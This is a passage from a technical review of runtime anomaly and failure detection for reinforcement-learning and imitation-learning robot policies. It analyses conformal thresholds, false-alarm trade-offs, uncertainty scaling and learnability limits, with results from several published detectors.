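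Suppose M = 1,000 and δ = 5%, so the claimed true positive rate is 95%. The sorted list has 5,000 errors, and the threshold is the 250th smallest. At most 249 nominal errors can be below it, and they belong to at most 249 of the 1,000 transitions. The rule would therefore raise an alarm on at least 751 of the 1,000 nominal transitions used to set the threshold. With δ = 1%, it would do so on at least 951. In general, the false positive rate on nominal steps is at least about 1 − Nδ, so lowering δ to claim a higher true positive rate causes false alarms on nearly every nominal step.

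The printed rule therefore limits how many nominal transitions escape an alarm, but not how many anomalous ones do. An anomaly can produce errors equal to or smaller than those in nominal flight. If the left engine fails during a phase when the policy never fires it, the transitions are identical to nominal ones and no threshold can separate them. How well a detector separates faulty transitions from nominal ones also depends on the strength of the fault, which cannot be predicted from nominal data.

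A guarantee on detection needs some assumption about the anomalies. For example, if an anomalous transition is at least as likely as a nominal one to have all five errors above the threshold, the printed rule would catch at least about 1 − Nδ of anomalous transitions. That is 75% in the example, less than the claimed 95%. Even a true 95% guarantee would be of little use by itself, because raising alarms at random on 95% of all steps would also achieve it.

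The problem seems to come from the direction of the score. Prashant and colleagues introduce conformal prediction with a score that is high for familiar data, so they correctly reject whatever falls below the δ position. A reconstruction error is low for familiar data, so the threshold should be near the top of the sorted list, at position (1 − δ) × M × N. In the example, that is the 4,750th smallest error. Only 251 errors are at or above it, and an alarm requires five of them from the same transition, so at most 50 of the 1,000 nominal transitions, or 5%, would raise one. There is no similar guarantee for how many faults would be detected.

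Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high true positive rate also makes the false positive rate high. They argue that their ensemble lowers the false positive rate because all five models must agree before it raises an alarm, and they chose the number of models with that rate in mind. Requiring agreement does reduce false alarms, but it also reduces correct ones. They leave further improvement of the false positive rate to future work.

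Their experiments do not test the guarantee. For each of four environments, they ran 2,000 episodes: 1,000 without changes, 500 with random disturbances to the actions and 500 with altered parameters such as gravity or mass. They report AUROC but no false positive rate at the threshold that δ selects. These are the AUROC figures, with those of PEDM and DEXTER for comparison:

| Environment | CVAEs, rare states | CVAEs, altered parameters | CVAEs, disturbed actions | CVAEs, average of both changes | PEDM, average of both changes | DEXTER, average of both changes |
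|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.714 | 0.809 | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.696 | 0.770 | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.737 | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

The CVAEs have the best average for changed environments in all four cases, although their lead over PEDM on Ant is small. DEXTER detected disturbed actions better than the CVAEs did in every environment except the lander. The paper also reports an overall AUROC, which exaggerates the CVAEs' advantage because it averages the results for rare states and changed environments for the CVAEs but includes only changed environments for PEDM and DEXTER. On Ant, this widens the lead over PEDM from 0.015 to 0.076.

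With an AUROC of 0.762, it is hard to set a threshold that catches most anomalous steps and keeps false alarms rare. If the nominal and anomalous scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that caught 95% of anomalous steps would also flag 74% of nominal ones, and a threshold that flagged 5% of nominal steps would catch only 26% of anomalous ones. Real scores may not be normally distributed, but conformal calibration can still only choose a point on the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Prashant and colleagues suggest improving the trade-off by predicting two steps ahead instead of one, which they say is more accurate but slower to raise an alarm.

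### From rates to alarms

At a false positive rate of 1%, a 500-step flight has five false alarms on average. If the steps were independent, 99.3% of fault-free flights would have at least one. At the 5% rate in the study by Mittag and Dazeley, the average is 25 per 500 steps.

Suppose instead that the engineer limits false alarms to 5% of episodes, which would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 9,750 per step if steps are independent. Suppose also that one episode in 1,000 has a fault and that the detector catches 95% of these. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 have a fault, and 95 of them trigger an alarm. Another 4,995 alarms come from the 99,900 episodes without a fault. Only 95 of the 5,090 episodes with an alarm, or 1.9%, have a fault, so an operator would investigate more than fifty false alarms for every real one.

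The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095% of episodes, with no loss of detection, for half of these alarms to be real. Conformal calibration on whole episodes could guarantee that rate only with more than 1,000 nominal episodes. The share of real alarms would still depend on how often faults occur, which the calibration data do not measure.

For a machine that runs continuously, a more natural measure is the average run length, which is the average number of steps until the first false alarm when nothing is wrong. If steps are independent, it equals 1 divided by the false positive rate, so a rate of 1% gives 100 steps. At ten steps a second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds on average. One false alarm a day would require an average run length of 864,000 steps, and an engineer would need at least a day of nominal data to estimate so low a rate from ranked scores.

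Clustering increases the average run length. If the same 1% of steps were flagged in unbroken runs of fifty, a new run would start only about every 5,000 steps, and an operator who responds once to each run might find that tolerable.

After a fault, the run length is the detection delay and should be short. Raising the threshold lengthens both this delay and the time between false alarms, so what matters is how much delay each reduction in false alarms adds.

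### The cost of a strict threshold

In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM's threshold is the highest held-out nominal score, which is an extreme case. Mittag and colleagues report an average delay of 271.9 out of 334 steps for PEDM. This average combines late alarms with missing ones, because they recorded a delay of 334 when a detector raised no alarm.

PEDM was slow to raise an alarm even when it separated faulty from nominal steps well. When the fault multiplied every movement of the lander by a constant, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 but took 297.3 steps on average to raise an alarm. The detector with descriptive statistics had an AUROC of 0.899 for this fault and took 26.9 steps with its percentile threshold. When the fault affected only the main engine, PEDM's average delay was 334.0 steps, so it did not raise an alarm in time in any of the twenty flights. Its shortest average delay for any of the nine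 faults was 115 steps.

A threshold at the maximum depends on a single score. If one held-out flight included a hard touchdown that the model predicted badly, the error from that moment would set the threshold for the whole descent. A fault in mid-air could then double or triple the usual errors without raising an alarm.

In the later study, Mittag and Dazeley set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile, and its average delay was 12.5 steps. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one covers six environments and only four types of anomaly, at different strengths. The threshold probably still explains much of the difference, since Mittag and colleagues attribute the long delays to it. The faster alarms came with false alarms on 4.9% of nominal steps, so some of the early alarms may have occurred by chance.

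The better threshold depends on the machine. A lander that can recover from a fault within a few steps needs an early alarm, while a slow process can wait for stronger evidence. Mittag and colleagues conclude that an engineer has to decide which measure of performance matters most, since the detector that ranks steps best may be among the slowest to raise an alarm.

### Alarms in time to prevent harm

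An alarm's usefulness depends on what happens next. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and carries it to a target. The trained policy succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts under normal conditions. They then made five changes and ran 100 attempts with each. An attempt counted as harmful if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimeters.

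They compared three detectors: a nearest-neighbor score on single states, a recurrent network that predicts several steps ahead, and PEDM. Each had a threshold at the 99th percentile of nominal scores. For every attempt with a drop, they replayed the same starting conditions and stopped the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the drop no longer happened. An alarm counted as a true positive only if it came early enough that stopping the arm would prevent the drop. On average, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change.

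By their count, a false positive is an alarm in an attempt without a drop. Most of these attempts took place in an altered environment, so many such alarms are correct by the definition used here. The results for PEDM were:

| Change | Drops in 100 attempts | Drops that stopping the arm could prevent | Drops with an alarm in time | Attempts without a drop but with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
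| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box twenty times heavier | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Box moves by itself | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

Averaged over the five changes, PEDM gave a timely alarm for 65% of drops and raised an alarm in 81% of attempts without a drop. The other two detectors did worse on both measures. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because any alarm in an attempt without a drop counts against the detector, while an alarm before a drop counts in its favor only if it is early. The 29% for the moving box also appears to include the 41 drops that stopping the arm could not have prevented, in which case even a perfect detector could not have exceeded 40%.

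The detectors had scored better on standard measures. When Haider and colleagues labelled every step in an altered environment as anomalous, all three detectors had an average AUROC of about 0.9. They were fairly good at detecting changes, but much worse at separating changes that led to a drop in performance from those that did not. This is unsurprising for a threshold set on nominal data, since calibration uses no information about harm.

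The box near the table's edge directly tests how the detectors handle rarely visited states. Its starting position was new, but the physics and sensors were the same as in training, so every alarm was false by the definition used here. Among the 88 attempts without a drop, the nearest-neighbor detector raised an alarm in 86%, the recurrent network in 70% and PEDM in 52%, although each threshold should have flagged only 1% of steps in normal operation. These rates are high partly because they count whole attempts rather than steps. Judging by the rewards, an attempt lasts about fifty steps, so a rate of 1% per step would produce an alarm in 39% of attempts if the steps were independent. PEDM's 52% is not far above that. The nearest-neighbor detector's 86% is much higher, as one would expect from a score that measures how unfamiliar a state is.

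Some of these false alarms would have been useful. The box fell in 12 of the 100 attempts, compared with none in the training environment, and PEDM raised an alarm in time for nine of the drops. But stopping the arm at every alarm would also have interrupted 46 attempts in which the box did not fall.

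## What lowers false alarms in unfamiliar states, and at what cost?

Raising the threshold enough to stop false alarms in unfamiliar states also makes the detector miss many faults in familiar ones. More selective methods exist, but most make the detector less sensitive to both faults and harmless steps in unfamiliar states. Broader training data is the main exception, at least for detectors that predict the next state.

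### Fitting the detector on broader data

An engineer can fit the dynamics model on flights that the finished policy would never make. The agent's early training flights are one source, because they presumably include many of the tumbles and fast descents that the finished policy avoids. The engineer can also mix random actions into the finished policy or start flights from unusual positions. Varied starts can cover valid states that no policy reaches from the usual one. Random actions help even in familiar states, for example by teaching the model what the main engine does at a height where the policy always fires it.

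The most direct evidence for this remedy is still the door experiment, in which retraining from both sides of the door greatly improved the detector's accuracy. Robot arms that learn by copying recorded human demonstrations seem to have the same problem. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) warn in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* that their detector depends heavily on how diverse the demonstrations are and may flag benign variations when the demonstrations are too alike. They did not measure how much adding demonstrations would help.

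How much broader training data weakens fault detection depends on the score. A dynamics model trained on fast descents predicts them better, so harmless ones score lower while a change in gravity stands out more. A distance or density score benefits much less. In the earlier example, a harmless descent at a speed of 0.9 had a Mahalanobis score of 16. If broader data doubles the standard deviation of nominal speeds, that score falls to 4, but so does the score of a lander that reaches the same speed because of a stuck engine. Broader data would therefore remove the advantage kernel density had on this fault in OOD-RL-Bench.

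Broad data can also make the threshold too high. Suppose 5% of the broad data's steps are crashes, with larger errors than any other steps. A threshold at the 99th percentile then lies among the crash errors, and a mid-air fault raises an alarm only if its error is as large as a crash's. It is safer to fit the model on the broad data and calibrate the threshold on flights like those expected in service. On a real machine, collecting fast descents on purpose may be too dangerous, and simulated descents help only if the simulator's physics is accurate at those speeds.

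### Dividing errors by the model's uncertainty

A detector can be more lenient where its model is unsure. It divides each prediction error by the standard deviation that the model predicts, as AWARE does. With an ensemble of M networks, that deviation can include their disagreement:

σ²_total = (1/M) Σ_m σ_m² + (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ̄)².

μ_m and σ_m² are the mean and variance that network m predicts, and μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part, which should grow in rarely visited states.

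Suppose ordinary gravity adds 0.02 to the lander's speed at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the detector raises an alarm when the scaled error exceeds 3. At a familiar speed, the ensemble predicts the gain correctly. At a rare speed, the networks disagree. Their average predicted gain is only 0.008, with a total standard deviation of 0.012.

| Speed | Gravity | Error | Error / 0.002 | Error / predicted deviation |
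|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Ordinary | 0.002 (typical) | 1 | 1 |
| Familiar | Doubled | 0.020 | 10 | 10 |
| Rare | Ordinary | 0.012 | 6 | 1 |
| Rare | Doubled | 0.032 | 16 | 2.7 |

With a fixed scale, the harmless fast descent raises a false alarm. Dividing the prediction error by the predicted deviation removes the false alarm, but the detector then also misses doubled gravity at this rare speed. It detects gravity above 1.3 times the usual strength at familiar speeds, but only above 2.2 times at the rare speed. If gravity vanished, the scaled error at the rare speed would be 0.7, lower than in ordinary flight, because the model's mistake happens to point in the same direction as the fault.

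But if all the networks predicted a gain of 0.008 with a deviation of 0.002, the scaled error would still be 6 and the false alarm would remain. Haider and colleagues suspected this kind of shared overconfidence in their own ensemble. PEDM's score, the distance from the actual outcome to the nearest of 1,000 samples, also reduces false alarms at the risk of missing real changes, because widely scattered samples are likely to include one near the actual outcome whether or not the dynamics have changed.

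### Separate thresholds for groups and phases

The engineer can keep the same scores but set a separate threshold for each group of states, such as slow descents, fast descents and touchdowns. Conformal calibration works as before, except that the detector ranks a new score only against held-out scores from its own group. The limit on false alarms then applies to each group, so low alarm rates in most states can no longer offset a group in which four out of five steps raise an alarm.

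A 1% threshold needs at least 99 calibration scores in each group, and a rare group may have too few. If fast descents make up 0.5% of steps, a calibration set of 10,000 steps contains about 50 of them. The smallest possible p-value is then about 2%, so a detector with a 1% threshold cannot raise an alarm during a fast descent, however large the error. The engineer must accept a higher false alarm rate there, merge the group with another, or collect 19,800 steps to get 99 scores.

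Even that number is optimistic because rare steps come in clusters. If a fast descent lasts 25 steps, the 50 scores come from only two descents. To rank whole descents and limit false alarms to 1% of them, the engineer needs 99 descents. At the same frequency, that takes 495,000 steps, or 990 flights.

Group thresholds also make some faults harder to detect. Rare groups tend to get high thresholds because the model predicts them badly. If a stuck engine tips the lander over, the lander moves from a group with a low threshold to one with a high threshold when an alarm would be useful.

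Several detectors for robot arms vary the threshold over the course of a task. FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, designed for policies trained by imitation, uses

τ_t = μ_t + h·s_t,

where μ_t is the average score at step t over some successful runs and s_t is a scale, which can depend on how much the scores usually vary at that step. FAIL-Detect then takes the largest scaled deviation from the average in each of a second set of successful runs, and sets h to the 95th percentile of these. Because each run contributes its largest deviation, the intended limit is that at most 5% of new successful runs raise an alarm at any point.

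Xu and colleagues tested detectors under changed conditions, using two robot arms that had to fold a red towel or clean up a spill. In the altered versions, the red towel started crumpled next to an unfamiliar blue spatula, or the cleaning towel was green when training had included only white and gray ones. The robots still often succeeded. One policy folded the crumpled towel in 58% of 50 attempts, and another cleaned up with the green towel in 76%. But with thresholds set using ordinary runs, most detectors did worse in the altered conditions, and sometimes nearly every successful run raised an alarm.

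Thresholds calibrated separately for each condition reduced this problem, but they were based on little data. In the altered conditions, the second set contained 23, 13, 14 and 14 successful runs. Ranking needs at least 19 to guarantee a limit of 5% on false alarms. With 13, a new run under the same conditions has a 1 in 14 chance, or about 7%, of exceeding all of them. Someone must also notice that the condition has changed and collect successful runs there before setting a threshold, so this method can't help the first time a crumpled towel appears.

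Thresholds that depend on elapsed time cause false alarms when the agent is merely slow. FIDeL, the detector by Rolland and colleagues, avoids this by matching each camera image to the most similar moment in the demonstrations and using that moment's threshold. It also sets a separate threshold for each patch of the image, which clearly helped on a soldering task, where anomalies tend to occupy a small area, but helped less on ten more varied tasks. Because FIDeL matches images by similarity, it can miss steps performed in the wrong order. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong sequence, each image may still closely match some moment of a correct demonstration.

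### Updating the model in service

A detector could also keep learning after deployment, so that a new but harmless state raises alarms for a while and then becomes familiar. In a simple version, the model moves its prediction a fraction η of the way toward the actual outcome after each step. If the prediction starts off wrong by d, the error after t steps is

d(1 − η)ᵗ.

If a slow fault instead changes the outcome by a further r at every step, the model keeps adapting to it, and the error settles at r/η. If r/η is below the threshold, the detector never detects the fault.

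The table applies this to the lander, ignoring noise. An alarm goes off whenever the error in the lander's gain in speed exceeds 0.006. The slow fault, which could be a gradually weakening engine, changes the gain by 0.00005 per step.

| | Frozen model | η = 1% | η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless new state, initial error 0.012 | False alarms never stop | False alarms for 69 steps | False alarms for 7 steps |
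| Sudden fault, initial error 0.020 | Alarm lasts | Alarm for 120 steps | Alarm for 12 steps |
| Slow fault | Alarm after 120 steps | No alarm | No alarm |

After 400 steps, the slow fault has altered the lander's motion as much as doubled gravity would. With η at 1%, the model lags the change by about 0.005, just under the threshold, so the badly weakened engine raises no alarm. An attacker could also avoid detection by introducing changes slowly.

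The engineer can keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare the updated model with it. In the example, their predictions differ by about 0.015 after 400 steps, which reveals the slow fault. A harmless new state also makes the two models differ, so someone still has to judge whether a fault caused the difference. But they can do so once for each region of states, instead of after every alarm.

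A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training it on a new region can worsen its predictions in old ones. A model updated only on recent flights may no longer predict an ordinary maneuver accurately, and may raise false alarms when the lander next performs it. Including old flights in the updates reduces this risk.

Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the conformal error limit instead of the model during operation. This has a similar drawback if the adjustment aims for a fixed alarm rate. A lasting fault raises the rate, and the adjustment then makes the detector less sensitive until the rate falls again.

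### Separating "unfamiliar" from "changed"

Unfamiliar states and changed dynamics require different responses, but a detector with one score can't distinguish them. An ensemble produces two scores, the disagreement among its networks and the prediction error, and an engineer can use both to choose the response.

| Disagreement | Error | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Ordinary operation | Continue |
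| High | Low | Unfamiliar state, ordinary dynamics | Proceed cautiously, record the data |
| Low | High | Changed dynamics or a faulty sensor | Stop or switch to a backup controller |
| High | High | Unclear | Return to a familiar state and check again |

No threshold can settle the last case, because a model with no data on a state can't reliably predict a normal outcome there. Returning to familiar states, where the networks agree, often settles it. The errors stay high there if gravity has changed, but drop if the earlier state was merely unfamiliar. This check delays the detection of faults that begin in unfamiliar states. Some faults may also prevent the lander from returning, so the detector needs a time limit after which it raises an alarm.

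Shared overconfidence can cause false alarms here too. If the networks agree on a wrong prediction in an unfamiliar state, the table's diagnosis is "changed dynamics", and the operator may take a healthy machine out of service.

You also can't tell from the error alone whether the machine or its sensors have changed. Nasvytis and colleagues built some test environments with noise in the observations and others with noise in the true state. In both, the observed next state can differ from the prediction, but the errors can follow different patterns. Suppose a lander's speed should rise from 0.50 to 0.52 and then 0.54, but a sensor briefly reads 0.62 instead of 0.52. The error is +0.10 at that step and −0.10 at the next, because the model uses the false reading to predict 0.64. If a gust had pushed the speed to 0.62, it would then rise to 0.64 as predicted, and there would be only one error.

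### Watching for failure

Many operators care more about whether the machine will fail than whether a state is unfamiliar. Recent detectors for robot arms try to predict failure directly. Most of them monitor policies trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but those policies also encounter situations missing from their training data. In these studies, an alarm is usually a false positive if the run succeeds, even if something did change.

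*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines two warning signs in a detector called FIPER. The first is the unfamiliarity of an observation, which FIPER measures with the imitating network of Burda and colleagues, trained here on observations from successful runs. The second is uncertainty in the policy's choice of actions. At each decision, FIPER samples many possible action sequences and computes their entropy, which stays fairly low if the samples fall into a few tight groups. Variance would be less suitable because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right has widely spread actions even when each option is sound.

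FIPER adds up each sign over a recent window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds, so an unfamiliar observation raises no alarm if the policy is still sure of what to do. The rule also preserves the conformal limit on false alarms. If each sum exceeds its threshold in at most a share δ of successful runs, both do so in at most δ of them. Raising an alarm when either sum exceeds its threshold could raise the limit to 2δ.

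Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel shape, and altered the objects or starting positions in some runs. The table shows averages over the five tasks and over limits δ from 1% to 10%, with alarm times given as a share of the longest allowed run.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm | Time of alarm |
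|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Varies, calibrated on whole runs | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signs | Constant, calibrated on whole runs | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both signs | Varies, calibrated step by step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either sign | Varies, calibrated on whole runs | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either sign | Constant, calibrated on whole runs | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either sign | Varies, calibrated step by step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

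Requiring both signs cuts false alarms by more than half in every case, but it misses more failures and raises the alarm later. Römer and colleagues prefer the method in the third row, mainly because its alarms come earlier. It still raises an alarm in one in three successful runs, compared with 76% for a detector that measured only how far an observation was from those in successful runs.

The conformal limit applies to the thresholds calibrated on whole runs, and only for runs like the calibration runs. The limit averaged 5.5%, but 13% to 16% of successful runs triggered an alarm even when both signs were required. The altered runs probably account for much of the excess. Römer and colleagues also trained the imitating network and set the thresholds on the same successful runs, which tends to make the thresholds too low. They note that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs. On the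 two tasks with real robots, they had only ten successful runs, too few for ranking to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9%.

Adding scores over a window also affects false alarms. Most successful runs raised an alarm when Römer and colleagues used only the current step's score. When they added up all past scores instead, the detectors recognized failures late and relied mostly on failed runs lasting longer.

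FIPER is weakest when the policy confidently takes the wrong action, because the second sign then stays low. It also needs a policy that can produce varied actions, so it cannot be used with the many reinforcement learning agents that always choose the same action in a given state. Römer and colleagues leave its use with reinforcement learning to future work.

#### Learning from failed runs

*SAFE* (2025) goes further and learns from examples of failure. It covers vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that follow written instructions on many different tasks. These robots will often face new tasks, so the paper calls it "overly restrictive" to treat every unseen situation as a failure. SAFE's detector is a small network that learns to separate successful from failed runs using the policy's internal activations.

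The detector performed better on new tasks than measures of distance did. Across four simulated benchmarks, one version had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks from its training and 0.78 on new ones. A score based on Mahalanobis distances to earlier successes and failures averaged 0.80 on the training tasks but only 0.67 on the new ones. On a real robot arm with thirteen tasks, no method exceeded 0.64 on new tasks.

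The thresholds carried over less well to new tasks. *SAFE* calibrates them on successful runs of the old tasks. On new tasks, the share of successful runs that raised an alarm stayed close to the chosen limit on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. *SAFE* also needs failed runs for training, which are costly or dangerous to collect on many machines. A detector trained on past failures may also miss a new kind of failure.

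Run length can distort these results, much as drifting scores distort tests of transition detectors. One of the simulators stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs are always the longest, and a detector that only counted steps would separate failed runs from successful ones perfectly. The AUROC comparison for this benchmark therefore uses scores taken at the same step in every run of a task.

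#### Asking a second model about the alarm

FIDeL, by Rolland and colleagues, adds a filter to an ordinary anomaly detector. When it finds an anomaly, it gives a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, a description of the task, the current image, a matching image from a demonstration and a map of the suspicious areas. The model then classifies the anomaly as a threat to the task or as harmless. Screws left on the work surface or a person walking past in the background should not raise an alarm, but a dropped soldering iron should.

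The filter addresses false alarms on benign anomalies, which are a large part of the problem. On the soldering task, counting benign anomalies as harmless lowered the share of harmless images that FIDeL correctly left unflagged by 23 percentage points. With the filter, FIDeL caught 85.8% of the images that showed a failure and raised false alarms on 25.2% of the others. These rates are per image, so they are not comparable with FIPER's per-run rates. The filter also dismissed a few real failures, and each call to the vision-language model takes time, so a detector with many false alarms runs slowly.

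All of these failure detectors give up some early warnings. If a motor weakens but the policy compensates, a transition detector may flag the change, while a failure detector correctly predicts that the run will succeed. An operator relying on the failure detector then learns about the motor only when the policy can no longer compensate.

Xu and colleagues also note that success can be hard to define. Many of their unusual runs succeeded, but slowly or with jerky movements, and they suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. This is reasonable if the task requires speed or smoothness, but relabeling the runs after an alarm would lower the false positive rate without improving the detector.

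### Penalizing anomalies during training

Instead of teaching the detector about unfamiliar states, a designer can teach the agent to avoid them. Kweider, Abou Kassem and Sandouk (2024), in *Anomalous State Sequence Modeling to Enhance Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called AnoSeqs. An agent first explores a simulator in which accidents cost nothing. Kweider and colleagues keep the sequences of states that led to no collision, damage or early end, and train an autoencoder to reconstruct them. A second agent then learns in the environment where safety matters, with the reward

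r′_t = r_t if η_t ≤ θ, and r′_t = r_t − βη_t otherwise.

Here r_t is the ordinary reward, η_t is the anomaly score, based on the reconstruction error, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The threshold θ is the 95th percentile of the error on the safe sequences, so about 5% of those safe sequences exceed it, and these are likely to be the rarer ones.

A false alarm in this setting changes what the agent learns. On a task where a simulated point has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, θ is 0.00427 and β is 100, so every flagged step lowers the reward by at least 0.427. An episode earned about 27, so 64 false alarms would cancel its reward. Suppose a shortcut would earn two points more than the usual route but takes the agent through harmless, unfamiliar states that cause twelve false alarms. The penalty would be at least 5.1 points, so the agent would learn to take the usual route.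 More experience of the shortcut wouldn't reduce the false alarms, because the autoencoder's training ended before the second agent started.

The penalty works like an exploration bonus with the sign reversed. It should lower the false alarm rate after deployment if the same detector monitors the agent, because the agent keeps to states like those in the detector's training data. But the agent also gets less practice in unfamiliar states, so it may perform worse when a gust or a collision pushes it into one.

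Kweider and colleagues compared AnoSeqs with the same learning algorithm without the penalty. The costs count safety violations, such as driving off the road.

| Task | Cost without penalty | Cost with AnoSeqs | Reward without penalty | Reward with AnoSeqs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot running between two boundaries | 471 | 418 | 1,431 | 1,189 |
| Point moving to a goal | 53.1 | 52.9 | 27.5 | 27.2 |
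| Simulated car | 19.7 | 15.3 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The car committed 22% fewer violations and lost about 5% of its reward, which is a good trade. The point agent's results hardly changed. The running robot's violations fell by 11% but its reward fell by 17%, so it committed slightly more violations per unit of reward. It commits a violation when it exceeds a speed limit, and part of its reward comes from running fast, so simply slowing down would produce this pattern.

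The robot may have lost reward because obeying the speed limit required it, or because false alarms kept it out of harmless states. Kweider and colleagues attribute the loss to greater caution, but they report no false positive rate, so their results can't separate the two explanations. When they raised the threshold, the robot's learning curves moved back toward those of the agent without a penalty, which would happen under either explanation. Counting the penalized steps that neither involved nor led to a violation would help decide between them.

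## What can transition monitoring not detect?

Better data and more selective alarm rules improve the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults, but only for faults that leave some evidence in the transitions. If a fault leaves no evidence, or too little to separate from noise, no detector that uses the same transition record can detect it, however good its model. Other faults leave clear evidence, and detectors miss them only because their models are inaccurate or they examine one step at a time.

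### States with no data

Suppose two simulators, A and B, agree on every transition in the lander's records. They differ only when the lander fires its left engine while upside down, which it never did in training. It then turns clockwise in A and counterclockwise in B. Training in either simulator would produce the same records and therefore the same detector.

In service, the lander fires its left engine upside down and turns clockwise. If it trained in A, this is ordinary behavior and an alarm is false. If it trained in B, the dynamics have changed and silence is a miss. The detector has the same information in both cases, so it raises an alarm with the same probability q:

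P(false alarm | trained in A) + P(miss | trained in B) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

Transition monitoring cannot detect a change that affects only a combination of state and action missing from the observed flights. In that case, any reduction in the false positive rate raises the missed detection rate by the same amount, so the monitor does no better than chance. More flights help only if they include that combination.

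If a combination is rare rather than absent, the two error probabilities add up to at least the probability that the records lack it by chance. If it occurs on one step in 10,000 and steps are independent, there is a 22% chance that 15,000 recorded steps don't include it. With 100,000 steps, that chance falls below 0.01%.

An engineer can judge transitions from unvisited states only by assuming something that connects those states to visited ones. Suppose the records cover speeds up to 0.6, where gravity adds 0.02 to the speed at each step. If the engineer assumes that this gain changes by at most 0.02 per unit of speed, the gain at a speed of 0.9 must be between 0.014 and 0.026. Doubled gravity would give about 0.04, which justifies an alarm, but a gain of 0.025 could be either normal or a fault. Physical knowledge can narrow the range further. If gravity adds the same amount at every speed,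 the gain measured in slow descents also applies to fast ones.

A lander's motion changes abruptly when a leg touches the ground, so a detector that assumes smooth motion may raise false alarms at unfamiliar touchdowns.

### When can a detector learn from nominal data alone?

Learning theory has a similar result. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call detection learnable if some algorithm trained only on nominal data approaches the lowest possible error, as the data grow, for every pair of nominal and anomalous distributions under consideration. They prove that detection is not learnable if all pairs are allowed.

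One obstacle is overlap, where the same data point can come from either distribution. A detector with false positive rate f and miss rate m makes errors on a share

(1 − π)f + πm

of all steps, where π is the share of anomalous steps. A rule that never raises an alarm is best when π is close to zero, and a rule that always does is best when π is close to one. To match the best rule for every π, a single detector would need f = m = 0, which overlap makes impossible. Nominal data can't reveal π, so they can't show which compromise is best. Overlap is common in noisy environments, because a gust can move the lander exactly as a weak engine would.

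Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap, detection is learnable with fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Dividing the lander's states into four million cells would meet that condition, but a finished policy never visits most of them. In a longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), they prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty is not just in choosing a threshold. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

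*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distributions. Even under this definition, separate nominal and anomalous distributions don't guarantee that detection is learnable, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample. Detection becomes learnable if every anomaly is at least a distance τ from every possible nominal point, or if either distribution has a sufficiently smooth density.

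One learning rule accepts a point as nominal only if no pair of distributions that fits the data could make it an anomaly. The rule never misses an anomaly, so all its errors are false alarms. If the only assumption is a minimum distance τ, the rule amounts to a nearest-neighbor detector that raises an alarm whenever a point is farther than τ from every recorded point.

That guarantee requires a lot of recorded data for the lander. Under doubled gravity, its speed goes from 0.50 to 0.54 in one step. The closest nominal transition, from 0.51 to 0.53, is only 0.014 away, so τ has to be smaller than that. If each of the six continuous state variables ranges from 0 to 1, putting every state within 0.014 of a recorded step would take at least 24 billion steps. A policy that keeps to a narrow band of states needs far fewer, but then every ordinary step well outside that band raises a false alarm.

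These theorems all assume independent data points, and Fang and colleagues wrote theirs with image classifiers in mind. The theorems therefore apply to consecutive transitions only by analogy. The argument with two simulators does not assume independence.

### Blind spots and bad models

Even a detector with an exact model of the nominal distribution can fail to distinguish some anomalies from normal data. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that for practically any score computed from a single data point, some anomalies are flagged exactly as often as normal data at every threshold.

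For example, suppose a detector scores only the size of its prediction error, and gusts make nominal errors positive or negative equally often. A fault then makes every error positive without changing its size. The lander drifts steadily off course, but the scores have the same distribution as before. A running average of the signed errors would reveal this fault within a few dozen steps, but it would miss a fault that makes positive and negative errors alternate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have to specify which anomalies matter before they can compare detectors meaningfully.

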